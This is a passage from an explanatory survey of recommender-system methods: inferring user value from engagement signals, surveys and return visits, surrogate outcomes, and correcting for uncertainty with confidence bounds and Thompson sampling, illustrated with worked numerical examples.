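A user's rating of a video, or their return two months later, is more direct evidence of user value than a click. But very few users answer surveys, and a return visit comes too late to help rank tonight's feed. Engineers therefore estimate the missing answers and outcomes from engagement signals, which brings back some of the problem of using engagement as a proxy for user value.

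### Value as a hidden variable

Psychologists can't observe depression directly, so they model it as a hidden quantity that influences how people answer a questionnaire, and work backwards from the answers. In their 2021 work at Twitter, Milli and colleagues treat user value in the same way. Each recommendation has a hidden variable *V*, which is 1 if the user values it and 0 if she doesn't. *V* affects how likely she is to click, reply or linger. These actions also depend on one another, since nobody can reply to a post without opening it. A diagram called a Bayesian network records which variables directly affect which. The goal is to compute

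$$P(V=1\mid \text{everything the user did})$$

and use this probability as the reward in place of the weighted sum.

The designer can't estimate this probability from the log alone, because the log doesn't record *V*. She has to choose one signal, the anchor, whose relation to value she already knows. Milli and colleagues studied notifications that recommend tweets, and used the "See less often" button as their anchor. They assumed that users never press it on a notification they value. They also assumed that users value half of the notifications the algorithm chooses and none of those that Twitter sends at random.

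Some invented numbers show how these assumptions produce an estimate.

1. Users open 20 per cent of the algorithm's notifications and 10 per cent of the random ones. Since random notifications have no value, 10 per cent is the opening rate for unwanted notifications. Half of the algorithm's notifications are unwanted, so 5 per cent of the total are both unwanted and opened. That is a quarter of all those opened.
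2. Users press "See less often" on 2 per cent of opened notifications. All these presses fall on the unwanted quarter, so users press the button on 8 per cent of unwanted notifications that they open.
3. Among opened notifications that also get a reply, users press the button on only 0.4 per cent. At 8 presses per 100 unwanted notifications, this means that 5 per cent were unwanted and 95 per cent were valued.

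A rarely used button can thus calibrate every other signal if the log is large enough. From three days of real data, Milli and colleagues estimated the probability of value at 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video, 0.84 after following a link and 0.93 after a reply. The model also captures combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the notification brought the user there (0.91), but not if the user was already in the app when she clicked it (0.64).

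These results depend heavily on the network. A version that treated all signals as independent, given value, produced negative probabilities for almost every signal. Adding links for actions that require another action first, such as opening a notification before replying to the tweet, removed most of the negative values. But most signals then counted as evidence against value, because the model did not account for people being more likely to press the button after opening a notification. Suppose users press it on 1.5 per cent of all notifications, 3 per cent of unwanted ones and 2 per cent of opened ones, and that a quarter of opened notifications are unwanted. A model that applied the 3 per cent rate to opened notifications would estimate that two-thirds of them were unwanted. Milli and colleagues solved this by letting the chance of a press depend on whether the user had opened the notification.

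The anchor must meet three conditions besides its known relation to value. Users must be more likely to press the button on unwanted items than on valued ones, whatever else they have done; otherwise, presses carry no information. Pressing the button must not affect their other actions. A press must also be equally strong evidence whether or not the user opened the notification first.

If the assumed relation between the anchor and value is wrong, the model measures something other than value. A football fan who gets five alerts a day may press "See less often" because she wants two, and the model will then infer that alerts she values are worthless. Milli and colleagues similarly rejected the "favourite" button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

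The network can also be wrong about replies. It implies that a user who has opened an unwanted notification is equally likely to press the button whether or not she replies. But someone enjoying an argument may reply instead of pressing it. Suppose people who reply to unwanted posts press the button 1 per cent of the time instead of 8. A press rate of 0.4 per cent among all repliers would then mean that 40 per cent of the posts they replied to were unwanted, but the model's estimate would still be 5 per cent. The model's actual estimate of 0.93 for replies is hard to reconcile with the data of Epstein and colleagues, in which the posts people replied to barely matched their values. Notifications may attract friendlier replies than feeds do, so both results could be right.

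Milli and colleagues mainly checked whether the estimates were in a sensible order, for example whether a retweet counted for more than a click. This is a weak test because they had revised the network after seeing implausible results. Comparing the estimates with survey answers, as they suggest, would be a stronger test.

### Predicting the answers of people who were not asked

Survey answers can also be used directly in the reward if a model fills in the missing ones. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which began as a 2021 workshop contribution, describes how Google researchers did this on a large commercial platform that they don't name. The surveys ask users to rate a recently viewed item from 1 to 5. About 2 per cent respond, and the log contains one answer for every few thousand engagement signals.

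Survey answers add information that behaviour lacks. In more than two million rated interactions, people who finished a larger share of an item tended to rate it higher, but people who finished the same share often gave very different ratings.

The system trains two neural networks together, a policy and a satisfaction model. The policy learns by REINFORCE, which makes an item more likely to be chosen again in proportion to the discounted reward that followed it. The satisfaction model predicts the probability that a user would rate an item 4 or 5. It reuses the policy's internal representation of users and items, which is learned from far more data than the surveys could provide. At first the policy trains on engagement alone, so that a poor satisfaction model can't distort its training.

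The reward is then engagement multiplied by predicted satisfaction. Suppose one user spends 10 minutes on a video with a predicted satisfaction of 0.9, and another spends 20 minutes on one with 0.7. The rewards are 9 and 14, so the less satisfying video still gets the higher reward. In live tests, this version reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. Setting the reward to zero whenever predicted satisfaction was below 0.75 gave better results, and would make the rewards in the example 9 and 0.

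They tested the system for over a month against the same policy trained on engagement alone.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Engagement that a separate model rates as satisfying | +0.23% |
| Engagement that a separate model rates as unsatisfying | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

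The changes are small, but the researchers altered only one of several components that propose candidates and left the final ranking model unchanged. The figures for likes, dislikes and dismissals are the most useful, because the satisfaction model used none of these signals. The two engagement measures rely on another model that predicts survey answers, so a bias in who answers could affect both the reward and the measure of its success.

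### Who answers, and what the question is

Most of the answers on this platform were favourable, and Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that people are more willing to rate things they enjoyed. They gave unfavourable answers three or five times the normal weight in training so that the model would learn to recognise dissatisfaction, then rescaled its predictions to match the actual proportion of unfavourable answers. That proportion reflects only the people who responded, and may be different among all users.

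The difference can change a ranking. Suppose a prank video satisfies half of its viewers, and satisfied viewers are three times as likely as dissatisfied ones to answer the survey. The prank will get 75 per cent favourable answers. A tutorial satisfies 70 per cent of its viewers, who answer at the same rate whether they liked it or not, so it scores 70 and ranks below the prank. If more people were surveyed in the same way, the prank's score would still settle at 75 instead of 50.

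The usual remedy for uneven response rates is to give extra weight to answers from groups that seldom respond. This works for differences that engineers can observe, such as age or country, but it fails if satisfaction itself affects who responds, because nobody knows how satisfied the users who didn't respond were.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop for 18 people from industry and academia, including staff from seven large platforms. Participants reported that it is hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. One reason is that "worth your time" is a low bar, so it barely separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube has used scales with mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".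 People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry.

Survey answers are stated preferences, but the company chooses which preference to ask about, and it can pick a question for the results it gives. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms have tried out wordings until the answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation.

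Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used models that predict survey answers. One reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predictions and real answers, which means the predictions explain 4 per cent of the variation in answers. Even weak predictions can change a feed when they apply to every post. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

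### User controls as signals

Buttons and settings such as "see less", "mute" and "block" let users state a preference without waiting for a survey, but on most platforms no more than a few per cent of people use them. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did, but 35 per cent left the numbers hidden when that was the default. Leaving a setting unchanged is therefore poor evidence that someone is happy with it.

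Rare signals can still be informative. A 2022 Facebook analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that people gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. When the company trained a model to predict dislikes and used it in ranking, its "worth your time" survey measure improved by 3.3 per cent and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

People also use controls to influence what others see. A 2019 study found Twitter users reporting or dismissing tweets to help their own account or a cause. Some platforms limit how much such signals can count. Tactical use is a direct problem for the hidden-value model, because it reveals little about whether the user valued the item.

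On 13 October 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that let users describe their interests and give feedback in their own words. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports that large language models interpret the text and that recommendations can change within the same session. Facebook combines the request with its existing signals, so later behaviour may outweigh it. For example, if a system scored a request to see less about an illness as −20 and each finished video about that illness as +1, twenty videos would cancel the request, even if the user watched them out of worry.

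Trattner argues that if a user explicitly pauses a topic, the pause should last for its stated duration, while the system's response to a softer request to "show less" can adapt to the user's behaviour. This distinction is sensible because a pause is an instruction, and watching a related video doesn't cancel it. A request to "show less" is vaguer evidence of what the user wants, and it can go out of date. The system could still misread either request, so Trattner wants platforms to show users how they interpreted it and let users correct the interpretation.

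### Return visits

People may watch something on impulse and regret it, but they have time to reflect before they open the app again the next week. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) builds on this difference, using a temporal point process (a statistical model of when events occur) to try to separate utility from engagement.

In models of this kind, what happens during one visit can raise the rate of later visits, and the effect then fades. How fast it fades helps to separate impulse from value. Suppose an evening of gossip adds 0.3 to the expected number of visits the next day, and the effect halves each day. An evening of useful videos adds only 0.1, but loses just 5 per cent of its effect each day. The total numbers of extra visits are

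$$\frac{0.3}{1-0.5}=0.6,\qquad \frac{0.1}{1-0.95}=2$$

Gossip looks three times as good as the useful videos when judged by the next day alone. By the third day the useful videos bring in more visits, and in the long run they bring in more than three times as many. Real logs mix short-lived and lasting effects, so the model has to estimate them from the timing of many visits. The method also relies on the assumption that lasting effects reflect value.

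*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) links value and return visits more directly. In its model, the rate of visits rises when the utility of recommendations exceeds a natural rate of decay, and falls when it doesn't. Under this rule alone, a satisfied user's visit rate would grow without limit, so the model adds a level of interest that falls with prolonged use. Showing more items now can then reduce visits later, so even a platform that optimises only for engagement has a reason to suggest a break.

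### When an early signal can stand in for a late one

A surrogate is an early measurement that predicts a late outcome. Doctors testing a drug against heart disease may measure cholesterol after a few months because heart attacks take years to appear. A recommender system might use the length of a new user's first session to predict retention, meaning whether she still uses the app months later.

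A surrogate needs to do more than correlate with the outcome. The standard condition, which goes back to a 1989 paper by statistician Ross Prentice, is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. For a surrogate *S*, a later outcome *Y* and a change of feed, this means

$$P(Y\mid S,\ \text{new feed})=P(Y\mid S,\ \text{old feed})$$

Users with equally long first sessions must be equally likely to stay, whichever feed produced those sessions. If engineers learned the relation between session length and retention from older data, it must also hold for current users.

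The condition fails in the following invented case. Under the old feed, 400 of 1,000 new users have a long first session, and these users are twice as likely to stay as the other 600. The company then optimises the feed for long first sessions, mostly by adding cliffhangers and padding.

| First session | Old feed: users | Old feed: retained | New feed: users | New feed: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
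| Long | 400 | 240 (60%) | 700 | 275 (39%) |
| Short | 600 | 180 (30%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 1,000 | 365 (36.5%) |

At the old rates, 60 per cent of the 700 users with long sessions and 30 per cent of the other 300 would stay, 510 in total, but only 365 do. The 400 users who would have had a long session anyway like the padded feed less, and 200 of them stay. Of the 300 users newly drawn into a long session, only 75 stay, because many regret how they spent the evening. Long sessions had been correlated with retention because keen users watched for longer, and lengthening other users' sessions did not make them keen.

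Session length still correlates with retention under the new feed, where 39 per cent of users with long sessions stay, compared with 30 per cent of other users. An engineer who checks only whether the surrogate still predicts retention will therefore find nothing wrong.

Some ranking changes on real platforms have had opposite short-term and long-term effects. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality adjustments, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, and watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was rising compared with a group whose feed had not changed. Cunningham and colleagues collected both accounts, which come from inside the companies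 and lack the detail needed to check them. Still, they suggest that the usual one- or two-week launch test can favour the wrong version.

Companies would struggle to run every test for two years, because each test needs many users and there are hundreds of weights to set. They could estimate from ordinary logs which engagement signals go with retention, but the example of the keen users shows how misleading that can be. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to find the weights that maximise retention.

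### Updating a forecast day by day

A system can forecast a delayed outcome early and revise the forecast as evidence arrives, instead of relying on a surrogate from day two or waiting until day sixty for the real outcome. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues developed this idea for podcasts on Spotify in *Impatient Bandits* (2023). Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues added theory and a live test in an extended version with the same main title (2025). A bandit is a learning problem in which the system observes the result of only the option it chose. The reward here is the number of days on which a user listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it.

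The method first uses data on past shows to estimate how listening on early days correlates with listening on later ones. This gives a prior, a range of plausible 60-day listening patterns for a new show before anyone has heard it. As people listen to the show, Bayes' rule updates the estimate for all 60 days, including those no listener has reached yet.

As a simplified example, suppose the only early measurement is the number of listening days in the first week. Past shows averaged 10 listening days in total and 2 in the first week, with standard deviations across shows of 4 and 0.8. The correlation between a show's two averages was 0.8. Individual listeners vary around a show's first-week average with a standard deviation of 2. A new show averages 3 days in its first week.

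| Listeners observed for a week | Forecast of listening days | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 14.0 | 2.4 |

When a show has only ten listeners, a good first week may be luck, so the forecast moves only part of the way towards that week's result. Beyond a hundred, more listeners barely improve the forecast, because the remaining uncertainty is about how the show will do after its first week, and resolving that requires waiting.

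Zhang and colleagues tested the updating method in simulations built from real listening records for 200 shows. The method picks shows at random, favouring those with high forecasts while still trying uncertain ones. They compared it with a version that used only whether users came back on the second day, and with one that waited for the full 60 days. The day-two version kept recommending worse shows however long it ran. The version that waited did no better until day 60, when the first full results arrived. The updating method did almost as well as a hypothetical system given every outcome immediately. When new shows kept replacing old ones, the updating method lost less than half as much reward as either alternative.

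Most of this success came from the prior. With an uninformative prior, the updating method did about as badly as waiting. The method therefore depends on new shows behaving like old ones, as a surrogate does. If producers learned to fill the first week with cliffhangers, the forecasts would be too high until later data corrected them.

Spotify then tested the method for two months on hundreds of millions of users, using a home-page shelf of podcasts new to each user. The live version used the forecasts to rank shows but did not deliberately try uncertain ones. Zhang and colleagues report a substantial improvement, and Spotify adopted the method for its podcast recommendations. The forecasts reduce estimation uncertainty about listening days, but they can't measure whether those days were good for the listener.

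### Correcting predictions with the rewards that are observed

A log with few survey answers is similar to a log with many outcomes still pending, since both contain plenty of engagement signals but only some of the rewards that matter. Training only on the records with a reward discards most of the log and gives unstable results, while training only on engagement signals introduces proxy error.

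Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, combine the two in a method called HyPeR. A model uses the context *x*, the item *a* and the engagement signals *s* to predict the reward *r* for every record. Where the log contains the real reward, it corrects the prediction:

$$\hat q(x,a,s)+\frac{o}{p(o=1\mid x)}\bigl(r-\hat q(x,a,s)\bigr)$$

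Here *q̂* is the prediction, *o* is 1 if the reward is in the log and 0 if it isn't, and *p* is the probability that *o* is 1. The corrected value then replaces the reward in a standard method for learning from logged data, which reweights each record by how much more or less often the new policy would choose the item than the policy that produced the log.

Suppose 1,000 people watch a video and the model predicts an average satisfaction of 0.80. Twenty of them answer a survey, and their answers average 0.10 less than the model predicted for them. Each answer represents 50 viewers, so the corrected average is 0.70. If the model's errors for individual viewers have a standard deviation of 0.4, the correction has a standard error of 0.09, so twenty answers are weak evidence that the model overestimates satisfaction. With 2,000 answers from 100,000 viewers, the standard error would be 0.009.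 The satisfaction model of Christakopoulou and colleagues has no such correction, so its errors become errors in the reward.

Takehi and colleagues prove that their method, HyPeR, gives the right result on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as the probabilities *p* are correct and the earlier policy had some chance of showing every item. Better predictions make the result less noisy. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, HyPeR outperformed existing methods.

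The proof assumes that the chance of observing a reward, *p*, depends only on the context. Surveys violate this if satisfied people answer more often, as with the prank video. Delays fit the assumption better, because whether a 60-day outcome has arrived depends on the date, not on how much the user liked the item. But *p* must also be above zero. It is zero for a podcast released last week, because no listener has a 60-day outcome for it yet, so its forecast can't be corrected.

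Takehi and colleagues also found that giving engagement signals extra weight during learning can produce a policy that earns more of the real reward. When data is scarce, the reduction in noise can outweigh the added bias. This benefit shrinks as the log grows, because more data reduces the noise but not the bias. The method covers only single decisions, so it ignores how one recommendation affects the next.

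### Why retention is itself a proxy

People return to apps for reasons other than value. Their friends may be there, they may know of no alternative, or they may open the app out of habit without thinking about whether they want to. Zhang and colleagues describe Spotify's aim as helping users form "listening habits". A habit of following a good podcast is valuable, but the number of listening days would be the same for someone who keeps a dull one on because it starts automatically every morning.

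Habit is a particular problem for models that infer value from lasting effects, because habits last too. In the earlier example, useful videos led to two extra visits. Suppose an app instead trains a user to check for notifications, which adds 0.08 to her expected visits the next day, and this effect shrinks by only 2 per cent each day. The habit would add four visits in total, so the model would rate it twice as valuable as the useful videos. Kleinberg and colleagues' model has the same weakness, since it treats opening the app as a reflective decision.

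Retention can also fall because a service has helped its users. Someone who finds a job through a careers site or learns enough Spanish for her holiday may no longer need to visit.

Well-being measures have so far been little help in checking whether retention tracks value. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes usually move these measures by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" ranking and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new ranking and those who had kept the old one for six months. Asking people directly whether their visits were worthwhile would be a more sensitive test. But a survey inside the app reaches only people who came back, so a company has to contact the others elsewhere to learn why they left.

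## Choosing between items when reward estimates are unreliable

A system that ranks items only by predicted reward treats a prediction based on ten listeners as being as reliable as one based on ten thousand. Several methods also account for how uncertain each prediction is. They assume that the designer has already chosen a reward, which in this section is a click, but a click rate can be measured accurately and still be the wrong target.

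### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a shop has 100 items that all have a true click rate of 10 per cent, and it has shown each one 50 times. Each observed click rate is an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest observed click rate will be about 21 per cent. If the shop moves that item to its home page, users will still click on it only 10 per cent of the time.

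James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest one favours items whose estimates are high by chance, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A larger catalogue makes the curse worse. Among 10,000 such items, the highest estimate would be about 26 per cent. More showings reduce it, and with 5,000 showings each, the highest estimate among 100 items would be only 11 per cent.

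The shop loses no clicks by its choice in this example because all the items are equally good, but it does when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose one of the 100 items has a true click rate of 15 per cent and has been shown 10,000 times, so its estimate is very close to 15 per cent. The highest estimate among the other 99 will still be about 21 per cent, so the shop will promote an item that gets a third fewer clicks.

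### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A lower confidence bound is an estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty:

$$\text{LCB}_i=\mu_i-k\,\sigma_i$$

The system chooses the item with the highest lower bound on reward, *μ<sub>i</sub>* − *kσ<sub>i</sub>*, where *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the estimated reward of item *i*, *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the standard deviation of that estimate, and *k* sets the degree of caution. If *k* is 1.64 and the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the true reward has a 5 per cent chance of being below the bound.

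Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a click rate with a beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each click adds 1 to *a*, and each showing without a click adds 1 to *b*. Suppose the prior for every item is Beta(1, 3), which has a mean of 0.25. Item A has had 300 clicks in 1,000 showings, and item B has had 4 in 8.

- Item A has a mean of 0.300 and an SD of 0.014, so its lower bound is 0.276.
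- Item B has a mean of 0.417 and an SD of 0.137, so its lower bound is 0.192.

Ranking by the mean picks B, and ranking by the lower bound picks A. Any *k* above about 0.96 would give the same result.

The SD in the formula measures estimation uncertainty, so it shrinks as data accumulates. Subtracting feedback noise instead would be a mistake. The SD of a single response to item A is 0.46 however many people have seen it, so subtracting it would penalise items for the ordinary unpredictability of clicks.

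A serious objection to choosing A is that, if the prior is right, someone who wants as many clicks as possible from the next showing should pick B. B's expected click rate is then 0.417, with only about a 21 per cent chance that its true rate is below 0.3. The optimiser's curse does not change this, because averaging over a correct prior already corrects for luck, however many items are compared.

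The reason for caution is therefore that the prior or the model may be wrong. Beta(1, 3) is optimistic for a catalogue in which most items get few clicks. With Beta(1, 8), which is less optimistic, the mean falls to 0.294 for B but only to 0.298 for A, so A ranks slightly higher even without a penalty. A lower confidence bound protects against an overly optimistic prior but loses some clicks when the prior is right.

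### Lower confidence bounds in a simulated shop

Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, extended their own 2021 conference paper on choosing recommendations by lower confidence bounds. Their reward model is ridge regression, which predicts clicks from a weighted sum of features and pulls the weights towards zero. The features combine a user's past product views with the product that the system might recommend. Ridge regression is equivalent to a Bayesian model in which each weight has a normal prior centred on zero, so there are exact formulas for a prediction and its uncertainty. For a feature vector *x*, the SD is

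$$\sigma(x)=s\sqrt{x^{\top}(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}x}$$

Here *X* has one row of features for each logged recommendation, *I* is the identity matrix, *λ* sets how strongly the model pulls weights towards zero, and *s* is the standard deviation of the feedback noise. The result is small if the log contains many recommendations similar to *x*, and large if it contains few.

Jeunen and Goethals used RecoGym, a simulator whose artificial users browse products and sometimes click on recommendations. An earlier policy generated the log by recommending products in proportion to how often the user had viewed them. The share of recommendations it made at random instead was zero, one in a million, one in 10,000, one in 100, or all of them. The catalogue ranged from 10 to 250 products.

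In the experiments on the optimiser's curse, each log covered 10,000 users and about 800,000 recommendations. Even if one recommendation in 100 were made at random, a product in the largest catalogue would be shown at random only about 32 times. The researchers then ran simulated A/B tests and measured the click rate and "post-decision disappointment", which is the predicted click rate of the chosen items minus their true click rate. A real shop could not calculate post-decision disappointment exactly, because it would have to estimate the true rates from observed clicks.

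With 250 products and no random recommendations, choosing the product with the highest prediction gave a click rate of 1.6 per cent and a disappointment of 5.2 percentage points. The researchers call this an overestimate by a factor of 3.25, which treats 5.2 per cent as the prediction. But they define disappointment as the predicted click rate minus the actual one, so the prediction would have been 6.8 per cent and the factor 4.25. Choosing by a lower confidence bound removed the disappointment and raised the click rate by 28 per cent, to about 2 per cent.

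The model's predictions were slightly too low on average in the training data, so a general tendency to overestimate cannot explain the disappointing results. The overestimates were concentrated among the items the model chose. One likely cause is that the earlier policy had shown products mainly to people who had already viewed them, so the model had little data on how everyone else would respond.

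When the log was completely random, caution reduced disappointment but did not significantly change the click rate, because all the products had similar uncertainty and the penalty barely changed their order. The gains were largest with large catalogues, small logs and little randomness, which Jeunen and Goethals consider the most realistic conditions.

They tried ten degrees of caution, starting from none. More caution always reduced disappointment, eventually making it negative, but did not always bring more clicks. The degree that brought the most clicks also brought disappointment close to zero, so measuring disappointment could help engineers choose *k*. They can do this by comparing predicted and observed clicks on the items they recommend, although they would still need a live test to confirm the gain.

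The simulated shop is much simpler than a real one. It has far fewer items than large catalogues, which have hundreds of thousands, and it generates clicks from a simple model. Each recommendation is also independent of the others, so the experiments don't show what happens when penalties build up over many steps.

Engineers can also be cautious without a reward model by capping the weights that correct a skewed log. A cap can only lower the estimated number of clicks for a new policy, since clicks are never negative, and it lowers the estimate most for policies that rely on rarely shown items. In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection, and Learning*, Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) propose a smoother alternative to a hard cap.

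Another option is to compare a new policy with the one already running. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, derives a training objective for ranking systems that guarantees the new policy won't perform worse than the earlier one, even when feedback is sparse. This guarantee is modest, but a company worried about harming a working feed may value it more than an uncertain improvement.

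### Cautious choice of ranked lists

A catalogue of 1,000 items can be arranged into about a trillion ordered lists of four. Almost none of these lists appear in any log, so engineers cannot measure the uncertainty of each one separately. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2022) solves this problem by building the bound for a list from bounds for its items.

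To do so they need a click model, which describes how people read a list. In the cascade model, a user starts at the top, clicks the first item that attracts her, and stops. If *θ<sub>a</sub>* is the probability that item *a* attracts her once she looks at it, the chance of a click somewhere in list *A* is

$$V(A)=1-\prod_{a\in A}(1-\theta_a)$$

This chance increases with every *θ<sub>a</sub>*, so replacing each one with its lower bound gives a lower bound for the whole list.

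Suppose the system must choose two items from A, B and a third item, D, which has a mean of 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.24. If the system uses the means, A and B are the best pair, with a 59 per cent chance of a click against 48 per cent for A and D. If it uses the lower bounds, A and D are better, with a 45 per cent chance against 42 per cent for A and B.

Cief and colleagues do the same for a model in which users may continue after a click, and for one in which attention depends only on an item's position. In all three models the best list contains the most attractive items, so the system only has to sort items by their lower bounds. This method is fast but may be too cautious. If the errors for different items are independent, they partly cancel, so a list is less uncertain than the sum of its items' uncertainties suggests.

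Their main theorem limits how much a cautious choice can lose. Let *A*\* be the best list, *Â* the list with the highest lower bound, *n<sub>a</sub>* the number of times users have looked at item *a*, *N* the number of items and *M* the number of contexts, such as different search queries. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$V(A^*)-V(\hat A)\le 2\sum_{a\in A^*}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(NM/\delta)}{2n_a}}$$

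The proof assumes that all the bounds hold. The chosen list's true value is then at least its lower bound. That bound is at least as high as the lower bound for the best list, or the system would have chosen the best list. The best list's lower bound is below its true value by at most the right-hand side of the formula.

The possible loss therefore depends on how much data the log has about the best items, not about the items the system chooses. If the earlier policy often showed the best items, the guarantee can be strong even when the rest of the catalogue is almost unexplored. But when the policy rarely did, caution does little to stop the system from missing them.

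In practice, the guarantee needs a lot of data. For a list of four items chosen from 1,000, in one context and at 95 per cent confidence, it limits the loss only to 56 percentage points after 1,000 looks at each of the best items, and to 5.6 points after 100,000 looks at each. Cief and colleagues found the intervals from their theory too conservative to use in experiments, so they tuned the width instead.

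They tested the method on the ten most frequent queries in a log from the search engine Yandex, keeping the top four results. They fitted a click model to the full log and treated it as the truth, then took samples of 1,000 records and generated new clicks with that model. Averaged over 500 runs, ranking by lower bounds gave better lists than ranking by plain estimates for almost every interval width and all three click models. The largest improvement came with 50,000 records. With much less data, even the good items have wide intervals, so penalising uncertainty does little to separate them from the bad ones.

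The cautious method also depends on the click model. It did worse than reweighting the log when the researchers generated clicks with the position-based model but calculated the bounds with the model in which users may continue after a click. When they swapped the two models, the cautious method did better. The bounds account for limited data within a model, but not for the possibility that people read lists differently from how the model assumes.

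Another result supports the view that caution protects against a bad prior. Cief and colleagues estimated a prior from all the items together, a technique called empirical Bayes, and on this log they got Beta(1, 8), the less generous prior used for items A and B above. It improved on a uniform prior mostly when they applied no penalty. A good prior and a penalty seem to have partly the same effect, so engineers should try improving the prior before adding more caution.

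### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

A live system can learn whether an uncertain item is good by showing it and observing the response. Many systems that learn this way choose the item with the highest upper confidence bound, *μ<sub>i</sub>* + *kσ<sub>i</sub>*. The table shows both bounds for items A and B, a third item C with one click in eight showings, and a new item that nobody has seen. It uses *k* = 1.64 and the prior Beta(1, 3).

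| Item | Clicks / showings | Mean | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 / 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.276 | 0.324 |
| B | 4 / 8 | 0.417 | 0.192 | 0.641 |
| C | 1 / 8 | 0.167 | −0.003 | 0.336 |
| New | 0 / 0 | 0.250 | −0.068 | 0.568 |

The bell-curve approximation produces the negative bounds, even though a click rate can't be below zero. The new item ranks last by the lower bound and second by the upper bound.

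Even item C ranks above A by the upper bound, although its mean is little more than half of A's. But one more showing without a click would reduce C's upper bound to 0.312, below A's. Ranking by the upper bound therefore gives few showings to items that look poor. With a fixed *k*, it might also stop showing a good item after an unlucky start, so standard versions increase *k* slowly over time so that such items can be shown again.

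Thompson sampling explores by making random draws. *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes a system that draws a random belief about the reward model from the current posterior distribution, then picks the action that looks best under that belief. For click rates, this means drawing one plausible rate for each item and showing the item with the highest draw. If each item were compared with item A alone, B would have the higher draw about 79 per cent of the time, the new item 34 per cent and C 11 per cent. As data accumulates, the draws for each item vary less and the system shows the weaker items less often.

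Because Thompson sampling gives every plausible item some random chance of appearing, engineers can also reweight the log later to correct for some items being shown more often than others. By contrast, a system that always shows the item with the highest bound leaves no record of how the same user would have responded to another item. *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* lists several uses of the method in recommender systems, and the podcast simulations by Zhang and colleagues also used this kind of random choice.

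### Recurrent exploration networks

A recurrent neural network reads a user's history in order and summarises it as a vector *θ*. Each item also has a vector, *μ*, and their product *μ*<sup>⊤</sup>*θ* predicts how relevant the item is to the user. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Context Uncertainty in Contextual Bandits with Applications to Recommender Systems*, argue that ranking by relevance alone can trap a user in one genre, much like the football viewer in the first section. Their recurrent exploration network adds two bonuses:

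$$\text{score}=\mu^{\top}\theta+\lambda_d\sqrt{\mu^{\top}(I+D^{\top}D)^{-1}\mu}+\lambda_u\,\sigma$$

The matrix *D* contains the vectors of items in the user's history. The first bonus has the same form as the uncertainty in ridge regression, and is large for items unlike those in the user's history. The second depends on how often the system has shown the item, with *σ* set to 1/√*n* for an item shown *n* times across all users. The weights *λ<sub>d</sub>* and *λ<sub>u</sub>* control the size of the bonuses.

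Suppose the football viewer watched all 500 football clips and both pottery clips. If football has the vector (1, 0) and pottery has (0, 1), the first bonus is 1/√501 = 0.045 for football and 1/√3 = 0.577 for pottery. With relevance scores of 0.6 for football and 0.3 for pottery, *λ<sub>d</sub>* = 1, and the second bonus ignored, pottery scores 0.877 and football 0.645, so she gets a pottery clip. If the system subtracted this bonus instead of adding it, pottery would score −0.277 and football 0.555, so she would get a football clip.

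The second bonus addresses a circular problem. Identifying which items are unfamiliar to a user requires good item vectors, but the network learns good vectors only by showing varied items. Wang and colleagues prove that with suitable weights the score is an upper confidence bound and that the average loss per recommendation, compared with always choosing the best item, shrinks towards zero over time. The proof assumes that rewards depend linearly on the vectors and that the system's estimates of the uncertainty in those vectors are correct. Wang and colleagues also report higher long-term rewards than other recurrent recommenders on synthetic and real datasets, but acknowledge that 1/√*n* may not reflect the true uncertainty.

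### Why the sign changes

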